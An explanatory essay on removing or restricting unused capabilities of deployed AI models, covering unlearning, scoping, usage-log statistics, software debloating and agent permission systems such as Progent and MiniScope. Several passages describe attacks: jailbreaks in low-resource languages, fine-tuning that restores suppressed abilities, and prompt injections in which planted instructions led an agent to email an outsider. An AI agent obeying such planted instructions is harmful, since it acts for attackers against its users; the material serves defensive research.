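# Removing Unused Capabilities from Deployed AI Models and the Cost in Rare Uses

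## What it means to remove an unused capability

A company that deploys a general-purpose AI model usually needs only a small part of what the model can do. Some of the unused capabilities can help attackers, and some add to the company's hardware costs, so researchers have looked for ways to remove them. A capability here is the ability to perform a particular type of task, such as writing Lisp code or answering in Icelandic.

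Suppose a software company's support assistant runs on a general language model and receives 10 million requests a month. Customers ask about invoices, passwords and error messages, and only ten requests a month are in Icelandic. The model can answer them because its makers trained it on text from the whole web, which is also why it can write sonnets and explain how viruses infect cells. Those ten requests are a rare use, meaning a legitimate task that makes up a very small share of a deployment's requests. The company faces a small version of the general problem, which is whether to remove Icelandic from the model and what happens to the ten customers if it does.

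### What there is to cut

A language model continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The weights connect neurons, which are arranged in layers. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sum and passes on the result. A neuron rarely serves only one skill. Many of the neurons that help produce an answer in Icelandic also help produce one in English, so removing parts of the model to eliminate one language can damage the other.

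Developers first pretrain a model on a huge body of text, which gives it most of its abilities. They then fine-tune it for a job such as customer support, using far fewer examples and changing the weights less at each step. LoRA, a common variant of fine-tuning that takes less computing power, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added weights.

Pruning deletes single weights, neurons or larger blocks from a trained network. To decide which parts to keep, developers run a sample of text, called the calibration set, through the model and record which parts matter for that text. If the calibration set contains no Icelandic, the weights that matter only for Icelandic will appear unused.

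Mixture-of-experts models have larger parts that can be removed. They contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to only a few of them. An expert that rarely receives tokens from support requests is an obvious candidate for deletion. The name "expert" is a little misleading, because the design doesn't guarantee that an expert corresponds to a subject or language a person would recognise.

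### Restriction and removal

The company could restrict the capability by putting a filter in front of the assistant that detects Icelandic and returns a standard apology. This restriction makes the capability unavailable in the deployment but keeps the weights that carry it. Removal deletes or changes weights so that the model itself no longer has the capability. The company can switch off a filter, but to undo a removal it needs a saved copy of the old weights or new training.

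The two can look identical from outside, since the customer gets no Icelandic answer either way. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make nearly the same distinction, between suppressing a capability and removing it, and they class most current methods as suppression. Filters on inputs and outputs only block the user's access to the ability. Training a model to refuse, or to match human preferences, changes its weights but mostly teaches it not to show abilities it still has. Unlearning is further training meant to remove specified knowledge or skills from a model, but Siddiqui and colleagues cite several studies in which the supposedly lost material came back.

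So testing a claim of removal takes more than asking the model. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* describes a test that Aghyad Deeb and a co-author developed. The tester fine-tunes the model on some of the facts it should have lost and checks whether its accuracy rises on the others. The facts are independent, so the training examples contain no information about the others, and a rise means that the weights still held them. The test does not apply directly to Icelandic, because a language is not a list of independent facts. A fair version would compare how much Icelandic text the reduced model needs to regain the language with how much a similar model that never learned it needs.

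For some dangerous subjects, there are models that never learned the capability. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) filtered the unwanted material out of the pretraining data, as a safeguard for models whose weights anyone can download and alter. A company that starts from somebody else's finished model cannot do this.

### Casper's argument for scoping

Stephen Casper, one of the researchers behind that filtering work, had earlier made a general safety case for leaving models without abilities they do not need. His LessWrong post *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (scasper, 2023) starts by observing that models keep abilities their developers have tried hard to suppress. Jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) and fine-tuning both bring these abilities out. He cited work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples undid a model's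 safety training.

Developers can patch only the failures they know about, and testing is of limited help in finding the rest, because somebody has to think of each test. But a model that has no capabilities outside its purpose cannot fail through them, even in ways nobody foresaw. Casper calls fitting a model to its purpose "scoping." He claimed only that no system needs to be able to do everything, not that all AI should be narrow, since many systems have a broad purpose.

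The safety argument for removing unused capabilities also applies to Icelandic. Attackers have gotten forbidden answers out of models by asking in languages with little training data, and Casper wanted scoped models to withstand such attacks. A company that removes Icelandic may prevent such attacks without having known they were possible.

The post was a research agenda and reported no experiments, and Casper raised two of the difficulties himself. A model can probably learn harmful things from harmless-looking data, so it may not stay limited to its intended purpose. A model trained only on strictly curated data may also not be capable enough for the work. A commenter added a third difficulty, that a model that knows nothing of harmful material may be bad at recognising it. For example, an assistant that does not know Icelandic could not tell an abusive message in Icelandic from a polite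 one.

Casper distinguished two ways to scope a model. Passive scoping keeps only the capabilities that the intended tasks need and removes the rest, while active scoping removes specific unwanted capabilities. Under active scoping, the support company might list virology and writing malicious code for removal, and Icelandic would survive because nobody listed it. Under passive scoping, the company would instead list what to keep, such as product support in its main languages, and Icelandic would be removed. Usage records encourage passive scoping, because a log of requests is in effect a list of what to keep. As with any passive scoping, users can then lose a capability they need because the developer overlooked it.

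What a developer wants to remove also matters. Casper distinguished between facts (such as the ingredients of a weapon), tendencies (such as dishonesty) and skills (such as writing some type of code). Most work on editing models had dealt with facts, and he knew of little on skills. Most capabilities that a usage record would show to be unused are skills, such as answering in Icelandic.

### Least privilege

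Computer security has had a rule like this for decades. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines it in its glossary (NIST's *least privilege*) as restricting users, and the processes that act for them, to the minimum access "necessary to accomplish assigned tasks". For example, a clerk who books seats is not allowed to print the passenger list. The rule is attractive for AI because it limits the damage from all kinds of accidents and break-ins, including those the designer did not foresee.

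In a master's thesis at MIT, Hernandez (2025) argued that developers cannot anticipate every attack or unwanted ability, so they should specify what a system is to retain and shut off the rest by default. He called this passive scoping. He also built a version of it using sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into more interpretable parts. His filters made models safer than LoRA fine-tuning or careful prompting did, and he judged that they could be improved further.

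As Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) point out in *No More, No Less*, deployed language models almost never follow least privilege; instead, one access point serves every user and every request. The support company most likely relies on a system prompt, a standing instruction to stick to product support. Delcourt, Baek and colleagues, who argue that applications should "stay in their lane", note that such instructions guarantee nothing, because any later text can override them.

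### Why fine-tuning leaves unused abilities in place

If the company fine-tunes its model on support tickets, the model might lose the capabilities those tickets don't require, without a separate step to remove them.

There is little reason to expect training to remove a capability just because the training examples don't use it. Each step adjusts the weights to lower the error on those examples. English support tickets produce no error about Icelandic, so training on them doesn't specifically remove Icelandic, and any loss is a by-product.

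Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied models small enough to check whether fine-tuning removes a capability. In one set-up, they built a network whose weights carried out a known program, counting how often a certain letter occurs in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count a different letter, on data in which the two counts always differed by the same number *q*. A network can get all of these examples right by keeping the old count and adding *q*. Across their set-ups, they found minimal changes of this kind. If *f* is the old capability, the fine-tuned model computes *g*(*f*(*x*)), where *g* is a small adjustment that they call a wrapper; in the counting task, *g*(*n*) = *n* + *q*. The old capability seems to have gone but is still there, and pruning a few weights or neurons, or training for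 a few more steps, could bring it back into use.

These were toy networks and some language models trained on simple children's stories. Larger models show a compatible pattern. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) compared fine-tuned models from the Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-2 families and found that fine-tuning mostly reuses and reweights internal channels already in the pretrained model.

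The test scores are less uniform than we would expect from the wrapper account. In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026), the scores of models fine-tuned to pick names out of text changed by between -4.33% and +3.04% on most general tests, and rose a great deal on one reading test. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) examined a heavier treatment, further pretraining on large bodies of code or mathematics. It found little to moderate forgetting, and less in larger models.

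*Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained two other small models to plan with a fixed set of software tools, then tested them on 100 general multiple-choice questions. Gemma fell from 84% to 67% and Qwen3 from 75% to 46%. Their retention, the reduced model's score divided by the original's, was about 80% and 61%. A lighter version of the training left Gemma at 69%, but a two-point difference on 100 questions means little. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), scores fell most in mathematics. On a set of school-level problems, they dropped significantly in six of eight models, by 0.25 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in one with 0.6 billion weights and by 0.12 in one with 14 billion. Scores on language tasks close to the training material hardly changed.

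Fine-tuning can significantly damage abilities outside its target, especially in small models, but that does not make it a removal tool. Nobody in these experiments chose which abilities would be lost, and we can't tell from a lower score whether an ability is gone or hidden by a wrapper. The support company could end up with an assistant that is bad at arithmetic but retains its virology knowledge.

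The same doubt applies to methods designed to cause forgetting. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026), a nearly pure case of passive scoping, trains a model to keep one chosen domain and forget everything else. The model still followed a wide range of instructions within the domain, but outside it harmless abilities degraded along with harmful ones, as the design implies. Yet after further fine-tuning on only 400 ordinary examples, about 40% of attacks succeeded, and the researchers concluded that the training had suppressed the harmful capabilities without fully erasing them. A model they trained from scratch on the domain data alone scored close to zero because it never learned to produce basic language. This helps explain why companies start from a general model and then have to decide what to remove.

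### Safety and running cost

A developer who removes capabilities for safety will often remove different ones than a developer who wants to save money. The safety benefit depends on how much harm a capability could do and whether anyone can restore it, and hardly at all on how many weights it occupies. For example, knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous might occupy so few weights that deleting it would save nothing, but the deletion would still be worthwhile if attackers couldn't reverse it by fine-tuning the model.

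Removing a capability lowers the cost of running a model only if it saves memory or computation. At two bytes per weight, a model with 100 billion weights needs 200 gigabytes of memory, and pruning a quarter of them in whole blocks frees 50 gigabytes. Whether someone could later retrain the lost abilities doesn't affect this saving. Different cuts save different resources, and deleting idle experts, for example, frees memory but barely changes the computation per token, because the router was not sending tokens to them. Safety measures can raise the cost, since a filter is another program to run on every request.

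Usage records are more helpful for cutting costs than for improving safety. They show which abilities are used enough to justify keeping, but they provide very little information about danger, because a dangerous ability may go unused for years before someone makes a harmful request, or may share most of its weights with an ability that customers need every day. Casper's argument does give a safety reason to remove unused abilities, but it applies to all of them, including the harmless ones, in the hope of removing the few that are dangerous.

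### Who bears the loss

All of this depends on the company knowing which capabilities are unused, which it can only infer from a finite record of requests. If ten of the 10 million requests in a month are in Icelandic, a sample of 100,000 could easily contain none. Statistics can partly answer how much can be inferred from a log about tasks it has never recorded. Siddiqui and colleagues see a similar limit in curated training data, which in practice cannot cover every ability a developer would want.

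The company will not see the mistake in its figures. If the assistant goes from answering all ten Icelandic requests to answering none, its overall success rate falls by only 0.0001 percentage points, even though the service has stopped working for those ten customers. Some of them will stop asking in Icelandic, so next month's log will contain even less of it, and the company will seem to have been right to cut it.

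In ordinary access control, someone wrongly denied a file sees an error message and complains, and the administrator fixes the mistake. This is one reason security engineers prefer to deny by default. But a model with damaged Icelandic may keep answering without any error message, in worse Icelandic and with worse advice, and a customer who has never seen the original model has nothing to compare it with.

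## Judging from usage records what is unused

Before the support company can remove anything, it has to turn its 10 million monthly requests into a list of tasks, then work out which capabilities those tasks need. AI companies have done the first step many times to learn how people use their products, but some choices that are sensible in a usage report are risky when deciding what to remove.

### From requests to capabilities

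*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the best-documented method. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses it to study conversations without having staff read them. A language model first writes a short description of what the user wanted in each conversation, leaving out private details. The system turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. The k-means algorithm then sorts the embeddings into clusters. Finally, a model names the clusters, and the system arranges them in a hierarchy from a few dozen broad categories down to thousands of narrow ones.

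Most usage studies analyse only a sample, but a company of moderate size no longer needs to. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of analysing 100,000 conversations at $48.81, so the support company could classify a whole month of requests for about $5,000, provided they are not longer than the conversations in that study.

Clio sorts conversations into broad categories fairly accurately. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, it put 94% into the right category, against 5% for random guessing. Rare topics are harder to sort. Tamkin and colleagues warn that the clustering can group outliers badly, and k-means assigns every request to a cluster. Ten Icelandic questions about invoices, for example, will probably be grouped with the English ones and go unnoticed.

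Privacy rules also hide rare uses. Clio discards any cluster that comes from too few accounts or conversations, because a small cluster could identify someone. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from Clio, gives 50 chats as an example of the minimum. In a sample of 100,000 requests, 50 is 0.05%, so a task with almost 5,000 requests a month could be missing from the support company's report. OpenAI's researchers saw results on ChatGPT use only for groups of 100 or more users, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Anthropic turns off Clio's minimums when it investigates abuse, and lets only a few authorised employees see the results. A company looking for rare uses could do the same.

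There is no standard method for working out which capabilities a recorded task used. A customer who asks why a payment failed may paste in an error message in German and expect the assistant to work out a date. The request is logged as "billing," although it also required German and arithmetic. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) used a model to label every topic clearly present in a conversation instead of one main topic. This would capture more of what a request involves, but it would still identify topics rather than capabilities. To identify capabilities, the company has to write down what each task requires, or disable a capability in a test copy of the model and see which recorded tasks the copy handles worse.

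The company then needs a threshold below which a task counts as unused. It could keep every task with at least 0.01% of requests, or 1,000 a month, but there is no statistical rule for choosing the figure. It could also count users instead of requests. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's business version, counted both messages and users, and found that messages were concentrated in fewer tasks than users were. A task that many people need occasionally can therefore fall below a threshold on requests but above one on users. Neither count measures the harm a failure would do, which can be serious even when few customers ever make the request, such as asking how to lock an intruder out of their account.

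Tamkin and colleagues advise validating Clio's results further before basing decisions on them, and they say that Clio cannot prove a pattern is absent. Removing a capability because no cluster mentions it would rely on Clio for such proof.

### Coarse and fine categories

Whether a capability appears unused depends heavily on how finely the developer categorizes user requests. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. OpenAI says the sample was 1.5 million conversations, from a service with 700 million weekly users. With categories this broad, a developer would find almost nothing to remove, because seeking information can draw on anything a model knows.

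A later study with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), looked at conversations donated by people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It describes OpenAI's 24 categories as deliberately coarse, since "seeking information" covers everything from medical symptoms to celebrity trivia. The study also clustered the conversations without fixed categories, which revealed uses specific to one country.

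In a random sample of one million Claude conversations analysed with Clio, the largest broad category, web and mobile app development, made up just over 10%. Below the broad categories were thousands of small clusters, including one in which people asked Claude to run tabletop role-playing games and another about modelling traffic flow. A developer who removed every capability used in less than 1% of conversations would keep app development and remove both of these.

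Very fine categories cause the opposite mistake. If the support company sorts billing questions by product, payment plan and currency, it may get thousands of types with fewer than 1,000 requests each, although all of them need the same ability to read an invoice. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026) counts the prompts that programmers wrote into their software, not how often they are used, and lists 14,176 for question answering, 3 for policy generation and only 4 for "natural language understanding." Question answering also requires understanding language, so the count of 4 greatly understates how many of these prompts need that ability.

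The company should group its requests by the capabilities it might remove, such as human languages, programming languages and subjects. Before removing any that fall below the usage threshold, it should add up the requests for all of them. If 2,000 task types have 500 requests each, every type falls below a threshold of 1,000, but together they make up a tenth of the traffic.

Real usage does have a large tail of this kind. *How Organizations Use AI* reports that a substantial share of messages fit none of its main task categories. In the March edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that usage had spread out since November. According to The Decoder, the ten most common tasks made up 19% of traffic on Claude.ai in February 2026, down from 24% three months earlier.

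Tasks that are rare on one service can be common on another, so a developer without good logs of its own may misjudge what is unused if it relies on another service's. *How2Everything* (2026) compared ChatGPT with two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Data analysis accounted for 0.4% of conversations in ChatGPT, and for 1.9% and 5.2% in the public collections. The paper attributes such differences to the fact that the collections were gathered from free public access points rather than a finished product. Tamkin and colleagues also found that WildChat has many requests for image-generator prompts, and that LMSYS has many conversations in which people are testing the model.

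Even 0.4% of conversations is a lot on a large service. If ChatGPT handles 2.5 billion messages a day and data analysis makes up the same share of messages as of conversations, it accounts for about 10 million messages a day.

### How much a count of zero can tell

Suppose the company draws 100,000 requests at random and finds none in Icelandic. If Icelandic makes up a share *p* of all requests and the draws are independent, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)^100,000. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 in 100,000. In general, after *n* independent observations with no cases, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, where 3 is the rounded value of −ln(0.05), or 2.996. Here the bound is 0.003%, so the company could still be receiving as many as 300 Icelandic requests a month.

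Samples of this size often miss tasks that real customers need. A task that makes up 0.002% of requests, or 200 a month, would appear in the sample twice on average, with a 13.5% chance (*e*^−2) of not appearing at all. The support company gets only ten Icelandic requests a month, so the sample would miss them about 90% of the time. The company would have to read three million requests for a 95% chance of finding even one.

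The rule of three applies to a single task that the company chose in advance. A company that removes every task with a count of zero from a long list will make many mistakes. If 1,000 task types each have a true rate of 0.002%, the sample will miss about 135 of them, which together account for 27,000 requests a month.

The Good–Turing estimate gives an approximate share of future requests that will belong to all unseen task types combined. It equals *N*₁/*n*, where *N*₁ is the number of task types that occur exactly once in the sample and *n* is the number of requests in the sample. This works because any request in the sample can be treated as if it had just arrived. Its type is new to the remaining requests exactly when that type occurs once in the sample, which is true of *N*₁/*n* of the requests.

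If 400 task types each occur exactly once in a sample of 10,000 requests, about 4% of future requests will be of types that the sample doesn't contain. For the support company, that is 400,000 requests a month. The company will not have planned for any of them, though some will need only capabilities it is keeping anyway.

The estimate also depends on the categories. With 24 broad ones, each will probably occur many times in 10,000 requests, so *N*₁ and the estimate of what is missing will both be zero. A classifier that creates a new category whenever a request is hard to classify will raise the estimate.

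Both calculations assume that requests are independent, but requests from the same person tend to be similar. Suppose the company collects its 100,000 requests by choosing 2,000 customers and reading 50 requests from each. A customer who writes in Icelandic probably does so every time, so the company has 2,000 independent observations of Icelandic use, not 100,000. The upper bound on the share of customers who write in Icelandic becomes 3/2,000, or 0.15%. If those customers are as active as everyone else, they could be sending 15,000 requests a month, fifty times the earlier bound.

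Drawing single requests at random from the whole month solves this for that month, but the company cares about later months, when other customers may be active. Even a full log of the month has this weakness. If all the Icelandic requests come from one customer who was on holiday in June, June's log contains none.

Repetition also makes the Good–Turing estimate too low. If one customer sends the same odd request twenty times, that type of request no longer counts as occurring once, even though the company has seen it from only one person. Counting how many different customers asked for each task is safer.

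### What the logs leave out

More data does not help if the need arises outside the period the data covers. Anthropic's March report drew on conversations from February 5 to 12. For its June report, Anthropic (2026) had switched to continuous sampling, and found that tax-related requests were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. They dropped sharply on April 16. A developer who judged the need for tax help from the February week would have missed this peak. Usage also varies within the week. Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, so a log of office hours would understate it.

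A full year of logs would cover the tax season, but it might not include an emergency. If the support company has never had a data breach, its logs contain no messages from frightened customers asking which passwords to change first.

People's habits also change. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) followed users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and people whose conversations are in WildChat, and found that the mix of tasks shifted in both groups. Bing Copilot users increasingly attempted complex tasks, so a log from their first months would have made some of the abilities needed for those tasks look less useful than they later became.

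Customers can also give up on a capability before anyone removes it. A customer who got a poor answer in Icelandic may have written in English ever since, and the company may remove support for Icelandic just when a newer model could have answered her well in it.

The company could ask its customers, though surveys have their own biases. Anthropic linked about 9,700 survey responses to usage data and found that people thought AI could do a larger share of their work than the records show it doing. This doesn't prove that the records miss real use, since the survey asked what AI *could* do. Anthropic also notes that the survey reached people who use AI more than most.

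Usage records can also omit entire groups of customers. The published Clio results exclude business customers and customers whose contracts forbid Anthropic to keep their data. A developer that uses consumer logs to justify removing a capability from a model that serves everyone is also deciding for businesses whose requests it has never examined.

The hardest uses to find are those in which the model needs an ability as part of another task. Suppose a customer asks in English why her bill went up and attaches an invoice in Icelandic. A language detector that reads only her message records English, but the assistant can't answer without reading Icelandic. Counting how often each expert in a mixture-of-experts model processes tokens may catch some of these uses, because the counts don't depend on how anyone labeled the request.

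### The precedent of software debloating

Software engineers have already tried deleting code that recorded use doesn't reach, a practice called debloating. A typical tool runs a program on a set of example inputs, notes which lines of code the runs execute, and deletes most of the others. The aim is a smaller program with less code for an attacker to exploit.

Xin, Zhang and Orso (2022), in *Studying and Understanding the Tradeoffs Between Generality and Reduction in Software Debloating*, show how this goes wrong with mkdir, a program that creates folders. They gave Chisel, a debloating tool, two examples, one that creates a single folder and one that creates a folder inside another. Chisel removed the loop that works through a chain of folders because the examples had used it only once. The reduced program handled both examples correctly but failed when asked for a folder inside a folder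 inside a folder.

They then tested several tools on 25 programs, using inputs the tools had not seen. On one of their two sets of programs, tools that made no allowance for unseen inputs produced reduced versions that behaved correctly on less than 44% of those inputs, and on less than 56% of the inputs that resembled the examples. Razor, a more careful tool that also keeps code that seems related to the recorded runs, reached 51% and 69%, but its programs crashed or hung on many inputs.

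*A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* (Brown, Meily and colleagues, 2023) tested 10 tools on 20 programs. Some of the tools work from recorded runs, and others analyse the code without running it. Only 22% of attempts on programs of medium or high complexity succeeded. Of the reduced programs that the tools produced, 36.6% could not carry out the functions they were supposed to keep. After stricter testing, the researchers judged that just 13% of all attempts had produced a sound and robust program. The security gains were mostly small.

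Test inputs reveal only the failures they trigger. In *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation*, Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues (2026) therefore worked out by hand which lines of 11 programs were needed for a chosen function. Two people did this independently and agreed closely. The researchers then compared the tools' results with the lines identified by hand. The table gives the average results for four tools that rely on recorded runs. The last, CovA, also analyzes the code to find related parts worth keeping.

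| Tool | Needed lines deleted | Unneeded lines kept |
|---|---|---|
| Blade | 71% | 9% |
| Chisel | 73% | 10% |
| Cov | 55% | 24% |
| CovA | 29% | 57% |

Tools that analysed the code without running it wrongly deleted at most 6% of the needed functions on average, but they kept between 66% and 85% of the unneeded ones. None of the tools did well at both keeping needed functions and removing unneeded ones.

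Error-handling code was often removed. For instance, mkdir has code that reports when the operating system fails to create a folder. A user cannot cause that failure by typing something different, so no set of recorded inputs would have kept the code from being removed. In rm, which deletes files, the tool Blade removed a check that stops the program from looping through the same folders. When Blade tested the result, the program deleted a system folder and crashed the test environment.

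These failure rates do not carry over directly to language models. A program cannot run code that has been deleted, but a model may handle an unrecorded request with abilities it kept for recorded ones. Cuts to a model could therefore do less harm to unrecorded uses, although shared abilities also mean that the cuts can damage recorded tasks. The programs failed because the examples came from ordinary use and the deleted code was there for everything else, and the same reason applies to models.

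In *Subdomain-Based Generality-Aware Debloating*, Xin, Kim and colleagues reduced the damage by keeping whole families of inputs instead of single examples. On ten small Unix programs, they removed half the code and still reached 95% generality, roughly the share of inputs that a reduced program handles correctly. For the support company, this would mean treating a few requests in Danish as a reason to keep all the Nordic languages, including Icelandic.

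Another option is to give different users different reduced versions. Amin Azad and Nikiforakis (2023), in *Role Models*, paid 60 web developers and administrators to spend an hour each on their usual tasks in one of three web applications. The participants used different features, so the researchers grouped people with similar habits and made a reduced copy of the application for each group. Depending on the application, this was 30–80% more effective at removing critical vulnerabilities than making one reduced copy for everybody, which has to keep any feature that anyone uses. But an hour of work is a very short log, and a Stony Brook University summary of this research lists collecting representative usage data among the main challenges of debloating web applications.

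## Restricting tools, answers and computation without deleting weights

A company that cannot be sure its log covers every legitimate task can restrict a capability instead of removing it. The weights stay in place, so the company can reverse a mistake by changing a setting. It can restrict the tools a model uses, the requests the model answers, or the computation the model performs while answering. These restrictions protect against different things and differ in whether a customer can tell the company has blocked her.

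### Tools

Suppose the support company turns its assistant into an agent, a model that carries out tasks by calling tools (functions in other software). The agent can now read invoices, reset passwords, issue refunds and delete accounts. Usage records are more reliable for tools than for languages or subjects, because each call is logged exactly and nobody has to infer from a request's wording what it required.

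Companies that rent computing and storage from a cloud platform can already trim permissions this way. The platform records when each account last used its permissions. An administrator chooses a period, such as 90 days, and gets a list of the permissions nobody used in that time. She withdraws the ones she considers unnecessary and can restore them if someone complains. For the support company, the list might include the agent's permission to delete accounts. Once the company withdraws it, an attacker who gains control of the agent cannot use it to delete accounts. But for most of the year, the list would also include permission to use the tool that produces annual tax statements.

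In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan observes that companies typically give an agent, for each task, every tool its role might require, which is often far more access than it needs. He argues that companies should withhold unneeded credentials before trying to detect misuse, because an agent cannot misuse a credential it does not have.

For ordinary software, reading the code is an alternative to using logs. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026) recounts how researchers built a tool called Stowaway to check more than 940 phone apps, and found that a third of them held permissions they did not need. This method would not miss a function that runs once a year, because rare uses are as visible in the code as common ones. Reading the code does not work for an agent, because the model selects which tools to call only when a request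 arrives. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes a language model as representing all possible programs at once.

An agent's log also records what the agent used, which may be more than it needed. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. If the support agent reads invoices through a tool that can also edit them, the log will show that tool in daily use, and the company will keep it.

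Permissions can also be more specific than access to a whole tool. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes which tools the agent can see, whether the current step requires the chosen tool, what the agent may pass to it (such as a recipient or an amount), how much of the result the model gets back, and what access the agent can give a sub-agent. For example, the support company could let its agent issue refunds of up to €50. This takes extra work because the agent frameworks audited in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) let developers choose an agent's tools but did not, by default, check whether each call was authorised.

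#### When a permission should expire

Even a permission that the task requires can be dangerous after the agent has finished with it. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts the permissions that are available but not needed at each step, then adds up the counts over all steps.

Suppose an agent reads a file, changes a setting and sends a message, and each step needs a different permission. If the agent holds all three permissions throughout, it has two unnecessary permissions at each step, for a total of six. If it receives each permission when it first needs it and keeps it afterwards, it has none at the first step, one at the second and two at the third, for a total of three. If each permission also expires after its step, the total is zero.

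Yu and colleagues calculated these totals for 12 workflows they had constructed. The averages were 26, 13 and 0, compared with 117 for an agent with every permission in its field. They then had a small model, Qwen2 7B, handle a simulated mail task. Some runs included an attack, a planted instruction to send a second message to an outsider. That message went out in all nine attacked runs where the permission to send persisted, and in none of the three where the permission expired. The model finished its legitimate task in all 24 runs, with or without an attack.

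That is a good result for expiring permissions, but the researchers told the system exactly what each step required. None of the 12 workflows included a retry, a branch or a second use of the same permission, which are the cases where an expired permission would block legitimate work.

#### Working out what a task requires

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has to infer the necessary permissions from the user's request. A language model turns the request into a list of rules about which tools the agent may call and with what arguments. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule.

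The rules sometimes have to change during the task. If a user asks the agent to do whatever an email says, the agent cannot know which tools it needs until it has read the email. The language model then proposes new rules, and a solver (a program that settles logical questions exactly) checks whether they allow any call that the old ones did not. Progent applies the new rules automatically if they only narrow the agent's access, but requires approval if they expand it. An attacker who has hidden an instruction in the email may fool the language model into proposing broader access, but the solver will detect the expansion.

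Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data that the agent reads. Without Progent, 39.9% of the attacks succeeded, and with it only 1.0% did. On a second benchmark, ASB, the success rate dropped from 70.3% to 3.9%. They report that agents completed ordinary tasks about as often as before, with a marginal drop for some models. Only 6% of rule changes in AgentDojo expanded what the agent was allowed to do.

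In these main tests, however, Progent approved every expansion automatically. This was meant to simulate a careless user, so the test is hard for security but easy for legitimate work, because nobody refused the agent additional access. When the researchers varied the setting, refusing all expansions gave the best security of the automatic options, while approving them allowed more tasks to succeed than keeping the first set of rules throughout. An older defence that removes whole tools before the task begins completed fewer ordinary tasks, because it could not allow a tool for one purpose and block it for another.

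*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) lets the user decide which permissions an agent gets. It uses OAuth scopes, the categories of permission that services such as Gmail already define for outside programs, and treats a scope as broader if it covers more tools. The agent starts with no permissions and submits a plan for each request. An optimisation program then finds the smallest set of permissions that covers the plan, and MiniScope asks the user to approve any not already granted.

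The optimisation is worthwhile. When Zhu and colleagues asked language models to choose the permissions instead, proprietary models found the smallest set 70–83% of the time and open models only 20–34%. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time. Zhu and colleagues also found six real connectors (links between an AI assistant and an outside service) with more access than necessary.

MiniScope's main drawback is that it interrupts users to ask for confirmation. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user. That is less than asking about every call, but people who constantly have to approve things tend to stop reading what they approve. Zhu and colleagues used synthetic requests because little public data on real ones exists and private data raises privacy concerns.

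There may not be a single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether their solution is unique. An agent might, for example, be able to complete a task with either permission to read every file or permission to edit one folder. Neither permission includes the other, so someone has to decide which is less dangerous.

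Neither Progent nor MiniScope bases its permissions on a record of past use, so a customer who makes an unusual request can get the necessary permission even if nobody has asked for it before. Their published results give little evidence of how often such customers would succeed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that developers should judge these systems by wrongful denials and the burden on users as well as by the attacks they prevent, and notes that the field has no agreed criteria.

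#### What a tool restriction leaves behind

Withdrawing a tool does not change the model, so an agent that cannot send email can still write a convincing phishing message for someone else to send. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) lists this as a limitation of Progent, which controls tool calls but not text. Tool restrictions also work poorly for agents that operate a computer by clicking, because the same click action can open an invoice or delete an account.

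A customer whose task needs a blocked tool has a fair chance of finding out that it is blocked. When Progent denies a call, it sends the agent an error explaining the denial, so the agent can look for another way or tell the customer what it cannot do. The company can also find the denied call in its log. But none of this helps with a capability that uses no tool, such as answering in Icelandic.

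### Answers

To stop the assistant answering in Icelandic, the company has to make it refuse. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues at IBM, 2024) compares several ways of making a model refuse everything outside its job. It tests them on three models that are now old, Mistral 7B, Granite 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

For each experiment they chose some tasks for the model to accept, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and others for it to reject, such as summarising news. They normally trained on 2,048 prompts of each kind, then tested the model on new prompts from both groups and on types of task in neither group.

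The simplest method was a system prompt that told the model to refuse other requests. All the other methods used this prompt too. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to answer accepted prompts correctly and to reply "I cannot answer that" to rejected ones. In preference training, it was shown both replies to each prompt and learned to favour the right one. A probe left the model unchanged and added a small classifier that accepted or rejected each request based on the model's internal activity.

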